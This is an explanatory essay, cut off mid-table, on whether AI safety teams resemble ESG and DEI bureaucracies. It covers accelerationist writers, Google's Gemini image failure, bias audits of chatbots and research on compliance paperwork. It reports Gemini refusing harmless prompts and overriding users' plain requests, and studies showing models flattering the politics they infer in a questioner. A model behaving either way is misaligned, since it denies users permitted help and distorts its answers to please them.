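# The claim that AI safety teams are the next ESG and DEI bureaucracy

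## Who makes this claim, and what exactly does it say?

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, several American writers have argued that the people companies employ to make AI ethical, inoffensive or safe are a new branch of an old bureaucracy. In their view, these staff resemble corporate ESG and DEI departments because they produce policies and audits, bring a political outlook and do little to reduce actual risk. These writers are often called accelerationists because they want AI to develop as fast as possible under few special rules. The comparison with ESG and DEI is mostly a summary of what they wrote, and none of the best-known texts behind it states outright that AI safety teams are the next ESG or DEI.

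ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the criteria investors and rating firms use to judge companies. *AI & ESG* (Czarnezki, Martin and Ballan, 2025) describes ESG as a field that expanded quickly, met a political backlash and stayed in steady use. DEI, short for diversity, equity and inclusion, covers the corporate policies and offices that deal with the representation and treatment of demographic groups.

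The AI side of the comparison covers three kinds of work. Trust and safety staff write and enforce rules on what users may do or see on an online service. AI ethics, which companies often call responsible AI, deals with bias, fairness, privacy and other social harms. AI safety aims to prevent AI systems from causing severe harm through misuse, loss of control or goals their developers didn't intend. Their budgets can move in opposite directions. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in Science in July 2023, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting trust and safety teams.

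People in AI ethics and AI safety also quarrel with each other, often bitterly. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) attributes much of this to competition for attention and money. Ethicists complain that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. The underlying disagreement is about whether existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity as a whole, is real. The ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, finds that calls for the other camp to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethicists. He also cites two preliminary studies suggesting that attention to AI safety has not hurt AI ethics and may have helped it.

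*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) warns that the AI ethics and AI safety camps are partly caricatures. It also reports that ethicists accuse the safety community of consisting mainly of highly educated white men who overlook discrimination, which is awkward for anyone who equates safety researchers with diversity officers. Accelerationists can still find some support in the paper, because both camps favour regulation and, despite their different politics, can end up asking for similar paperwork, such as impact assessments, which are written analyses of a system's possible harms.

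### Five claims under one slogan

The argument runs together five claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

- Legal pressure creates the staff, because vague rules make it risky for a company to go without them.
- Their work enforces an ideology, usually a progressive one.
- Their organisations outlive whatever purpose they had.
- The costs protect large firms, which can afford compliance when start-ups cannot.
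- The feared risks have no scientific basis.

If companies hire safety staff because of the law, the staff's personal politics hardly matter. Heavy compliance costs would favour Google over a start-up even if every feared risk were real. Someone could accept all these arguments about law, ideology, institutional survival and cost, and still want far more research on how to keep control of powerful AI systems.

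### The texts, from 2022 to 2026

Brian Chau, a mathematician and software engineer, made an early version of the argument in UnHerd (2022), about three weeks after ChatGPT appeared. He wrote about OpenAI's content filter, a program that scores a text between 0 and 1 on categories such as hate, self-harm and violence, and flags it above a threshold. He objected to the hate category, which he thought broad enough to catch true statistics about demographic groups, but not to limits on threats or on sexual content involving minors. He looked up the eight people who wrote the paper on the filter and found none who seemed overtly partisan. One had an interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and another had been a consultant at McKinsey. Chau concluded that the filter came from "external laws and organisations" and not from any employee's wish to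 censor.

He took that explanation from the political writer Richard Hanania. Hanania's 2021 essay *Woke Institutions is Just Civil Rights Law* starts with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination by race and sex. Courts and regulators then broadened what counted as discrimination. After the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a hiring test could count as discriminatory because groups scored differently on it, whatever the employer intended, unless the employer could show that the test related to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Employers could not know in advance what would satisfy a judge, and judges often looked at what other employers did, so firms copied one another and hired permanent staff to keep up with the changing standards.

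Hanania relies here on the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Jack Sutton, who surveyed 279 organisations. The share with an equal-employment or affirmative-action office rose from zero in 1967 to 40 per cent in 1985. Hanania argues that once such an office exists, it gains a power base and lobbies for itself. He accepts the implication that plain quotas would have been simpler to obey and would have needed no permanent office. *Civil Rights and Wrongs* (2023), Quillette's review of his later book, points out that he blames the interpretation and enforcement of the statute, not the statute itself. Dobbin and Sutton treat the pattern as a general feature of American law, which lets Chau extend it from hiring to AI.

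Chau gives little evidence for extending his argument from personnel offices to chatbots. He quotes one sentence, from another paper with an OpenAI author, which describes the "protected classes" of discrimination law as "a useful initial framework" for thinking about bias in language models. This shows that researchers borrowed a legal category, but Chau names no regulator, lawsuit or legal department that pressed OpenAI to build the filter, and no rule that would have made a chatbot's answer unlawful.

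Mike Solana is a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and writes the newsletter Pirate Wires. In *Robots are Racist*, published in April 2023, he mocked Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher and perhaps the best-known AI ethicist, as a political activist who wanted attention. He was more respectful of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent advocate of stopping AI development. Solana thought Yudkowsky's recent proposals hysterical, but said he had written "more cogently about AI risk, and for longer, than almost any other thinker". He also agreed with Gebru on several points, including the harm of deepfake pornography and the danger that a system able to replace everything would centralise power. The piece doesn't discuss compliance departments. It supports the claim about ideology for only one ethicist, and Solana takes the worry about dangerous AI seriously.

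A year later, Solana directly rejected merging the two fields. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes him calling the "purposeful confusion of terms" absurd, because protecting civilisation was obviously a different task from deciding how many women in headscarves should appear in generated pictures of mechanics. He thought the confusion served "people obsessed with the DEI stuff", who were "very good at navigating bureaucracies". This is a charge of bureaucratic capture, with AI safety as the field being captured.

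Yudkowsky told Albergotti much the same, saying that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair need different names. Nelson, who had led the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disagreed. She said that safety work had a broad meaning from the beginning and that the British government tried to narrow it. Institutions also blurred the line. The US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, and Google moved 90 per cent of an AI ethics group into its trust and safety team. By June 2024, when Axios published *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024), many on the right took clumsy guardrails on image generators as proof that the big AI companies were "woke". The broad label also caused unease outside the right. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, which raised concerns about surveillance and workers'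 power, warned that "safe AI" could entrench policy in a bureaucracy of standards and reporting requirements.

The closest thing to an explicit ESG comparison is one sentence in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). It describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and lists twelve names for it, starting with "existential risk" and including "ESG", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "de-growth". The list includes neither DEI nor the term "AI safety". Andreessen groups these ideas together without explaining how, for example, a sustainability report resembles a test of whether a model can help build a weapon. He also writes that the enemies are bad ideas and "not bad people", so the manifesto doesn't fit well as an attack on a class of employees. He later criticizes institutions that are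 "frantically trying to justify their ongoing funding", but names none.

Four months earlier, Andreessen had described a mechanism behind the claim about large firms. In the essay that SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, he divided campaigners for regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely want reform, and "Bootleggers", who make money from it. He argued that the bootleggers win and the result is regulatory capture, in which rules insulate established companies from competition. *AI 2027*, published later in Chau's newsletter From the New World, makes a similar point. It describes AI regulations as "jobs programs for lawyers" whose fixed costs keep start-ups out. In Andreessen's scheme, a sincere safety researcher is a Baptist, who is perhaps naive but isn't the one who profits.

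Hanania (2024), in *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau*, interviewed Chau that March as the founder of a new think tank, the Alliance for the Future, a Washington non-profit that campaigns against AI regulation. In its manifesto, the Alliance opposes new agencies and licensing schemes as ways to lock out competitors, and calls AI the free speech issue of the decade. It quotes Pirate Wires on the failure of Google's Gemini image generator and blames government policy for political bias in AI products. Chau made the same argument in 2022, but about civil rights law rather than a presidential executive order. The manifesto is mainly directed against "well-funded activists" and regulators, and barely mentions corporate safety teams.

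In *Progressive "Groups", AI, and Diminishing Returns*, published in From the New World after the November 2024 election, Chau asks why progressive advocacy groups survive if, as many people argue, they lose elections for the Democrats. He answers that nobody holds them to account. They can turn anger on dissenters within their own side, and they suffer no consequences when opinion swings back. He writes that AI safety advocates "are rapidly becoming structurally identical" to such groups, with unaccountable money from the technology billionaire Dustin Moskovitz and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Chau cites DEI as an earlier case in which opinion flipped suddenly, not as the origin of AI safety.

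The essay also states the claim about science most bluntly. Chau calls the movement against existential risk "entirely unscientific", partly because he expected progress from ever larger models to slow. He adds that at effective altruist conferences he attended, people answered published results with hypotheticals, and members of grant-making foundations lied to him about what they would fund.

In Chau's 2022 account, law creates staff who filter content, whereas in this essay private donors pay for advocates who ask for laws. Both may be right about different organisations, but the remedies differ. Repealing a vague rule might eliminate compliance jobs but would not affect a foundation grant. There is little in either account about safety researchers inside AI companies, whose jobs depend on those companies' managers.

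Chau came closest to the slogan in The Blaze's *Trump's AI vision*, written after the same election. He urged Donald Trump to ban the goals, audits and non-profits for equity, climate, "algorithmic justice" and "AI safety" that were tied to President Biden's executive order on AI. This does group AI safety with ESG and DEI causes, but the grouping was not entirely Chau's invention, since Biden's order had itself covered equity, climate change and extreme risks. Other writing that sounds like the slogan is about regulation. Chau (2025), in UnHerd, predicted that state bills against disparate impact would lead to a "complex of AI censorship and compliance". *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, is also about state bills, and in 2026 The American Conservative's *Democrats Weaponize AI Regulation to Push DEI* criticized a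 Colorado statute.

A cruder version circulated in 2026. The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* alleges that Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded out of concern about safety, mainly built a content filter that shields progressive opinions from challenge. Andreessen had raised a similar alarm in June 2023, as Fortune's *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* (2023) reported. The Dossier's evidence is a few prompts for readers to try, one of which asks whether the model would misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The article doesn't count refusals or compare responses across political topics. It also claims that AI companies lobby for a "regulatory moat" and that the fear of runaway AI is "largely a distraction", though it concedes that some people in the field sincerely want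 protection against superintelligence. It mentions neither ESG nor DEI.

### Brian Chau's record

Because Chau wrote so much of this material, people who discuss it also bring up his own record. He no longer runs Alliance for the Future, whose *About Us* page lists him among its alumni as former executive director. Its chairman is the computer scientist Perry Metzger, and its board includes Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the effective accelerationism movement. In 2024, while Chau was still director, Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* collected his public statements. He had repeatedly called the United States a "Black Supremacist country", described many young women as "undateable", and written that diversity is often a euphemism for bias against white people and men. Chau did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

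Chau's remarks are a good reason to doubt that he is a neutral judge of diversity work. They have no bearing on whether vague law leads companies to hire compliance staff, a point Hanania took from two academic sociologists, or on whether regulation favours large firms, which Andreessen and others argue independently of Chau. The same report gives a stronger reason to doubt his reliability. Transformer found several false claims in the Alliance's campaign against SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI, including that the bill would create a body with "police powers" that could jail developers for doing research. Readers therefore have reason to check each of Chau's factual statements, and to give little weight to those with no other source, such as the story of the lying funders.

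## Did Google's Gemini failure come from a diversity bureaucracy?

Solana and Chau both took their best evidence from a product that Google had to withdraw. At the start of February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (Hetzner, 2024) described viral images, including a Black George Washington and racially diverse soldiers in Hitler's army. Gemini refused equivalent requests for pictures of white people. Google had paused the feature by 22 February, when *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) listed Elon Musk among the critics calling the company "woke".

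### From request to picture

The most detailed public description of the machinery comes from Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, who relied on anonymous people close to the project. Suppose a user types "show me an auto mechanic":

1. The chat model recognises that the user wants a picture and passes the request on.
2. A smaller language model rewrites the request to fit Google's diversity rules. One mechanic becomes several, such as "an Asian auto mechanic in overalls laughing", an African American woman holding a wrench and a Native American in a hard hat.
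3. The rewritten prompts go to a diffusion model, which makes pictures by turning random noise into an image step by step. It first checks the prompts against ordinary safety rules on things like self-harm, children and real people.
4. It generates the images, checks them against the same rules and returns them to the user.

Earlier, while training the rewriter, Google used a third language model to generate artificial examples for it to learn from. The company's full diversity "preamble", which was several pages long, guided this third model. Google trained the rewriter with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a low-compute technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

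The process, as described, doesn't check whether variety makes sense for a given request. That hardly matters when a user asks for a picture of a mechanic, but rewriting a request for a German soldier of 1943 in the same way would produce the kind of picture that went viral.

Solana suggested to one person close to the safety system that diversity was, in a way, the product. The person agreed and said that "we spend probably half of our engineering hours on this". That figure has since been widely repeated, including in the manifesto of Alliance for the Future, but it is one anonymous person's guess. It's unclear whether "we" means the people building the image safeguards or everyone on Gemini, and whether "this" includes the ordinary safety checks. Solana also spoke of "three entire models" for adding diversity, but he describes only two, the rewriter and the model that wrote its training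 examples, since the chat model would exist anyway. I trust the outline of the pipeline more than the estimate, because the outline fits Google's explanation of the error.

### Who wanted it?

Solana found that product teams generally embraced this design, whereas the slogan would lead one to expect that a compliance office had forced it on reluctant engineers. The Responsible AI team "really championed" it. Trust and safety staff were much less keen, and the people closest to the project described them as pragmatic. Researchers who work on catastrophic risk don't appear in Solana's account.

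Solana thinks Google has a diversity bureaucracy, but he places it mainly in human resources, one of the few departments that connect Google's isolated teams. He obtained screenshots in which engineers were told to avoid phrases such as "sanity check" and "dummy variable". But he calls the politics a symptom of a deeper fault, that "nobody's in charge", and says the zealots thrive because no one else at Google exerts any influence. He reports that the Gemini team had a warning about "overdiversification" before launch, yet nobody he interviewed could name the person responsible for the failure. If he is right, Google could have dissolved the Responsible AI team and still shipped products despite its own staff's warnings.

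Google's explanation was narrower. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president answering for the feature, said that Google had tuned it to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. The first part of this explanation fits the pipeline Solana describes well. The second omits the important part, the reason the excess caution fell on requests for white people. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, conceded more in a letter to staff that Hetzner quotes, writing that some responses had "shown bias" and calling this "completely unacceptable".

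Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, first thought Google was scared of bad press, since technology companies have long been sensitive to accusations of bias. He changed his mind after users tested Gemini's text answers. Gemini wouldn't help promote meat, and it couldn't readily say whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had done more harm. Thompson decided that timidity couldn't explain a chatbot that volunteered such opinions, and he blamed the company's culture. He called for Google to remove politically motivated employees and the managers who indulged them, possibly including Pichai. He also quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who argued that a request for Vikings or hockey players is "the base case, not an edge case". That is a good objection to Google's account, because a few minutes of testing with historical prompts should have exposed the problem.

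Former employees also blamed Google's culture. Block and Reingold (2024) report in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* that engineers had to list the "DEI impact" of even tiny software fixes. Of the evidence about Gemini, this is the closest to the paperwork that the claim describes. But their most prominent source, Shaun Maguire, worked in Google's venture capital arm and left in 2019, more than four years before the launch. Google Ventures called his claims about its hiring "baseless". Another source, David Kiferbaum, was a business manager. Both can speak about hiring and office politics, but that is different from knowing who approved a prompt rewriter. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in March 2024 that the company hadn't fully understood why Gemini leaned left in many cases.

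These explanations are largely compatible. Google plainly built diversity into the product on purpose, and a workplace where people feared objecting would help explain why nobody stopped it. There is weaker evidence for a bureaucracy, meaning an office that imposes procedures and outlives its purpose.

The obvious reply from people worried about catastrophic AI risk was that this was a failure of AI ethics and had nothing to do with their field. Some of them also saw Gemini as a reason to do more technical work on controlling AI. A rich company, facing no emergency beyond a race with its competitors, had released a system that overrode what its users plainly asked for. Whether Google did this by accident or by design, they argued, a plan for controlling much more powerful systems can't depend on companies avoiding stupid mistakes.

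### Did Biden's executive order cause it?

Chau offered a legal explanation, as he had for OpenAI's content filter. In From the New World's *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism*, he argued that President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, "likely contributed to Gemini's far-left ideology". Alliance for the Future's manifesto makes the connection without the word "likely". It claims that Google's technical report refers to the order "as motivating its content policies", and quotes a sentence as proof.

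The sentence is genuine, but it explains how Google chose outside testers. It appears in *Gemini* (2023), by Google's Gemini Team. Google picked groups with expertise in several fields, "including those outlined within" the executive order, an earlier set of White House commitments and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. The fields were autonomous replication (an AI copying itself without human help); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cybersecurity; and societal risks. The societal risks included "representational and distributional harms", but also "neutrality and factuality".

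The testers could not have shaped the model they tested, because Google gave them a version from December 2023 that had already been through safety training. They designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently. They were also testing Gemini Ultra, whereas Raghavan says the image feature ran on a separate model, Imagen 2. The testers could still have influenced later tuning indirectly, because Google wanted them to find areas for improvement and might have acted on a complaint about stereotypes. Chau doesn't cite such a complaint, or any federal instruction about images.

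Chau's "smoking gun" is even weaker evidence. It is a section on bias datasets, which he considers the likely direct cause of Gemini's refusal to depict white people. *Gemini* describes those datasets as tests that Google ran on the model. One of them, the Bias Benchmark for QA, gives a score from −1, for answers that counter stereotypes, to 1, for answers that reinforce them. Gemini's average was close to zero, and a model trained to contradict stereotypes should have scored well below that. Chau also reads accuracy scores near 99 per cent as "near total ideological conformity", but several of these tests check whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to, and a high score mostly means that the test has become too easy.

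Chau had a stronger case about fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers shape how a model answers. He said that political slant enters at this stage, and later research gives him some support. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites work showing that models start near the political centre and that instruction tuning moves them left.

### The "woke AI" order

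An executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025 referred to Gemini's pictures. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), published in the Federal Register, does not name Google but describes a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios, 2025).

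The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and DEI is the only dogma the order names.

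The order applies only to government purchases. A company can meet its neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as its evaluations or its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). But if an agency cancels a contract because the company hasn't complied and hasn't fixed the problem in a reasonable time, the company pays for removing the model. So an order against diversity rules gives AI companies a reason to hire people to document political neutrality, which should trouble opponents of AI bureaucracy a little.

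The order doesn't mention catastrophic risk. But Goldman (2025) observed in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* that the accelerationists now running AI policy in Washington had pushed aside both the fairness experts and the researchers worried about extinction.

OpenAI was already moving in the direction the order wanted. A week before the signing, OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) promised "objectivity by default" and new tests for political bias. The results came that October in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each, running from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal version complains of "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". Another model, GPT-5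 thinking, then graded each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing political questions without good reason

The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of the older GPT-4o and o3. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show any political bias. The figure is low partly because it counts every response, and most people aren't asking about politics. OpenAI wrote the test, ran it on its own models and supplied the grader.

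Anthropic's test is more persuasive in one respect, because the company's own models did not score highest. The test gives a model matched requests from opposing political sides and compares how it handles them. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, just ahead of Grok 4 at 96 and two of Anthropic's Claude models at 95. GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

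### Are chatbots still biased?

Early evidence that chatbots lean left came from questionnaires. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests and found that it leaned left. Many others found the same in later models. ChatGPT has changed many times since, and by 2026 researchers were asking whether such questionnaires measure the right thing.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three kinds of political survey to six models, and all six leaned left on all three. They then added a sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. On 500 strongly partisan questions, the share of answers closer to Democratic opinion fell from 70–77 per cent to 14–43 per cent. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less. The models seemed to answer as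 if anyone giving them a survey was an academic who wanted a liberal answer, so a good part of their default lean may be flattery.

Barmettler compared abstract opinions with concrete decisions. On a Swiss election questionnaire, 66 models landed to the left of the average member of parliament. But when Barmettler gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked for a vote, most agreed more with parties of the centre and centre-right than with any others. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 98 per cent of the time. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98 per cent of the referendums in the main version of the test, so Barmettler left it out of the comparison.

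Tests that force a short answer give starker results. In June 2026 the Washington Post tested several chatbots with a limit of 30 words per answer (Schaul, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, 2026). GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, according to AInauten's summary (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The same article cautions that some positions the test counted as right-wing conflict with scientific consensus, which makes balance a doubtful goal on those questions.

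In October, a Cornell professor's design studio asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them not to hedge. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The same month, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) described a test closer to ordinary use, in which researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 Swedish political issues. Five of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok deviated sharply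 on migration, crime and gender.

None of these studies looked inside a company to see who caused the slant, but Barmettler found that a model's country of origin did not predict its position on the questionnaire. Chinese models sat in the same centre-left cluster as American ones, though their makers presumably have no American-style DEI department. Shared training data and methods are a more natural explanation, and some companies may also train their models on the outputs of others. Grok is the clearest recent case of a company's politics showing up in its chatbot, and the Chalmers researchers point to its owner, Elon Musk, who has said openly that he wants Grok to be closer to his own views.

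## Do AI rules breed the kind of compliance work that ESG and DEI did?

The comparison with ESG and DEI assumes that those programmes produced a lot of paperwork and changed very little. Researchers have found this to be true of some of the most common diversity programmes but not of others. ESG has a more basic problem because raters can't agree on how to measure it.

### What the paperwork achieved

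Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) is the main account of what sociologists call symbolic compliance: offices, policies and paperwork that signal obedience to a rule without changing the outcome. Like Hanania, Edelman starts with vague civil rights law. Personnel managers and lawyers responded to it with grievance procedures, training and written policies. Defence lawyers then presented these in court as signs of good faith, and judges came to accept them. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec sees the same pattern in financial regulation and draws three conditions for it from Edelman's work: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries.

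Frank Dobbin, in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, adds that personnel managers exaggerated the legal danger to sell their remedies. He writes that the remedies kept going because of "evidence that they work in court", not evidence that they work.

The court evidence is good. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found, in a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, that judges relied more and more on the mere existence of such policies. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to examine who won. Law students recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of policy, office or procedure. A judge "deferred" by counting one of these in the employer's favour without seriously checking whether it worked. In district courts, this happened in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s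 and 1980s, and in over 35 per cent by 1999.

Each policy or procedure that a judge accepted without examining its adequacy was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. The drop was only slightly larger when the judge examined the policy and found it adequate. In one New York case, the company's rules told a woman to report harassment to her supervisor, who was the man she was accusing. The court acknowledged the flaw but ruled for the company, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do". Written opinions can't show whether the policies persuaded judges or just gave them a respectable reason for a decision they had already made.

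Whether the programmes changed workforces is a separate question. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, combined federal staffing data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each one adopted its programmes. They then estimated how each programme changed the odds that a manager came from a given group:

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
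|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |

These gains came from a low base. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women went from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of managers. Firms also chose their own programmes, and those that appointed staff may already have been keener to change. Still, putting someone in charge seems to have worked better than training everyone, and it also made training and mentoring more effective.

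*Why Diversity Programs Fail* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2016) reports on a later analysis of more than 800 American firms over three decades. Five years after firms made training compulsory for managers, the share of black women in management had fallen by 9 per cent on average. After firms introduced formal grievance procedures, the shares of white women and of every minority group except Hispanic men fell by 3 to 11 per cent. Mentoring raised the shares of several groups by 9 to 24 per cent, yet only about a tenth of firms offered it. About half of midsize and large firms had grievance systems, which, Dobbin and Kalev write, employers felt they needed "if only because judges like them".

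Critics of DEI can fairly cite the results on compulsory training, but the dedicated office, which they object to most, was among the measures that worked. Hanania and Chau complain that vague law burdens employers, while Edelman complains that it demands too little of them. Chau proposes fewer rules, whereas the research on discrimination suggests rules with results that somebody can check.

There is no agreed way to measure ESG performance. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six leading raters on the same 924 companies. The correlations between their ratings ran from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Differences in weighting explained only 6 per cent of the disagreement, and differences in coverage explained 38 per cent. The other 56 per cent came from measuring the same thing in different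 ways, as when one rater judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) still find some signal in the scores, especially about stock returns. Anyone who has to certify that an AI system is "fair" faces much the same difficulty, because there is no agreed way to measure fairness either.

### Ball's route from a framework to a law

The most careful attempt to show AI rules going the same way is Ball's essay in Pirate Wires, from November 2024. The argument runs as follows:

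1. In January 2021 Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards, to produce a framework for managing AI risks. NIST published it two years later.
2. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 cited the framework repeatedly, as a guide both to how agencies use AI and to how they regulate companies that use it.
3. The White House budget office then issued a memo called M-24-10. It required an impact assessment for every use of AI that affected rights or safety, outside the military and intelligence agencies. Staff had to repeat the assessment periodically and whenever the model changed.
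4. Bills in Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado carried the approach into private business. A company using AI for "consequential decisions" about jobs, loans or housing would have to assess whether it might disadvantage a protected group, and run a risk programme modelled on NIST's framework. A Texas draft added a list of banned uses.

Ball feared that, without asking Congress, a president could also extend the memo's rules to federal contractors and grant recipients, which employ over a fifth of American workers.

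The step from voluntary guidance to state law is the strongest part of the argument. Once a statute names the framework as its standard, a company takes a legal risk by ignoring it. A privacy group had already complained to the Federal Trade Commission about OpenAI, partly because it wasn't following the framework. Ball also points out that the bills shared some wording because their sponsors belonged to one working group, convened by a non-profit whose corporate members include the largest technology companies. He traces impact assessments to American environmental law, where the equivalent studies can delay construction for years.

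Ball quotes the framework accurately but selectively. He presents it as a guide to preventing every conceivable harm and puts its words "impacts" and "consequences" in quotation marks. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the part that defines those words, describes impacts that "can be positive, negative, or both" and mentions opportunities to increase the good ones. Ball dwells on bias, but NIST lists managing harmful bias as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which also include reliability, security and privacy. The passage he quotes about systems that "exacerbate existing disparities" also gives the example of a system that people with disabilities can't use.

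The bullet-point summary above the Pirate Wires version of Ball's essay is less reliable than the essay itself. It confuses the framework with a separate document, a memo from the budget office, and it applies the word "omnipresent" to systemic bias. The essay uses that word for human-cognitive bias, meaning the mistakes people make when they interpret a system's output. The copy on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has no such summary, so an editor may have introduced the errors.

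According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, more than 240 organisations contributed to the framework over 18 months, and their comments are public, so Ball's description of rules made "behind closed doors" doesn't fit it well. The description fits the state working group better, since little is known about which lobbyists and consultants took part. Ball is also right that the framework was already out of date when it was published, since it mentions generative AI only twice in 42 pages.

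All three of Krawiec's conditions are present here. The framework is broad, nobody has defined what a successful assessment would achieve, and many consultants are ready to write assessments. Laws built this way are very likely to produce some symbolic compliance.

But Ball is writing about anti-discrimination paperwork. He says that none of these measures concern "killer robots, or exotic bioweapons", and contrasts them with California's SB 1047, which did address catastrophic risk and drew far more public attention. His criticism therefore doesn't apply to the people who test whether a model can help make a weapon.

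### The laws about catastrophic risk

SB 1047 has to be judged separately. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and it aimed to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors.

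The early version would also have created a new office, the Frontier Model Division, to collect safety certifications and issue guidance. The Alliance for the Future falsely said this office could jail developers for research, but it would have had no power to arrest anyone. The claim had a small basis, because developers would have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. That could have made it a crime to lie to the state, but not to do research. Wiener removed both the office and the perjury provision in August 2024, leaving a small board to update the rules.

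Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions or in high-risk settings. His reasoning favoured regulating AI by its use, roughly as Colorado had done, and Ball considered that type of law worse than one aimed at catastrophic risk.

California and New York then passed narrower laws. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law.

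| Law | Who has to comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
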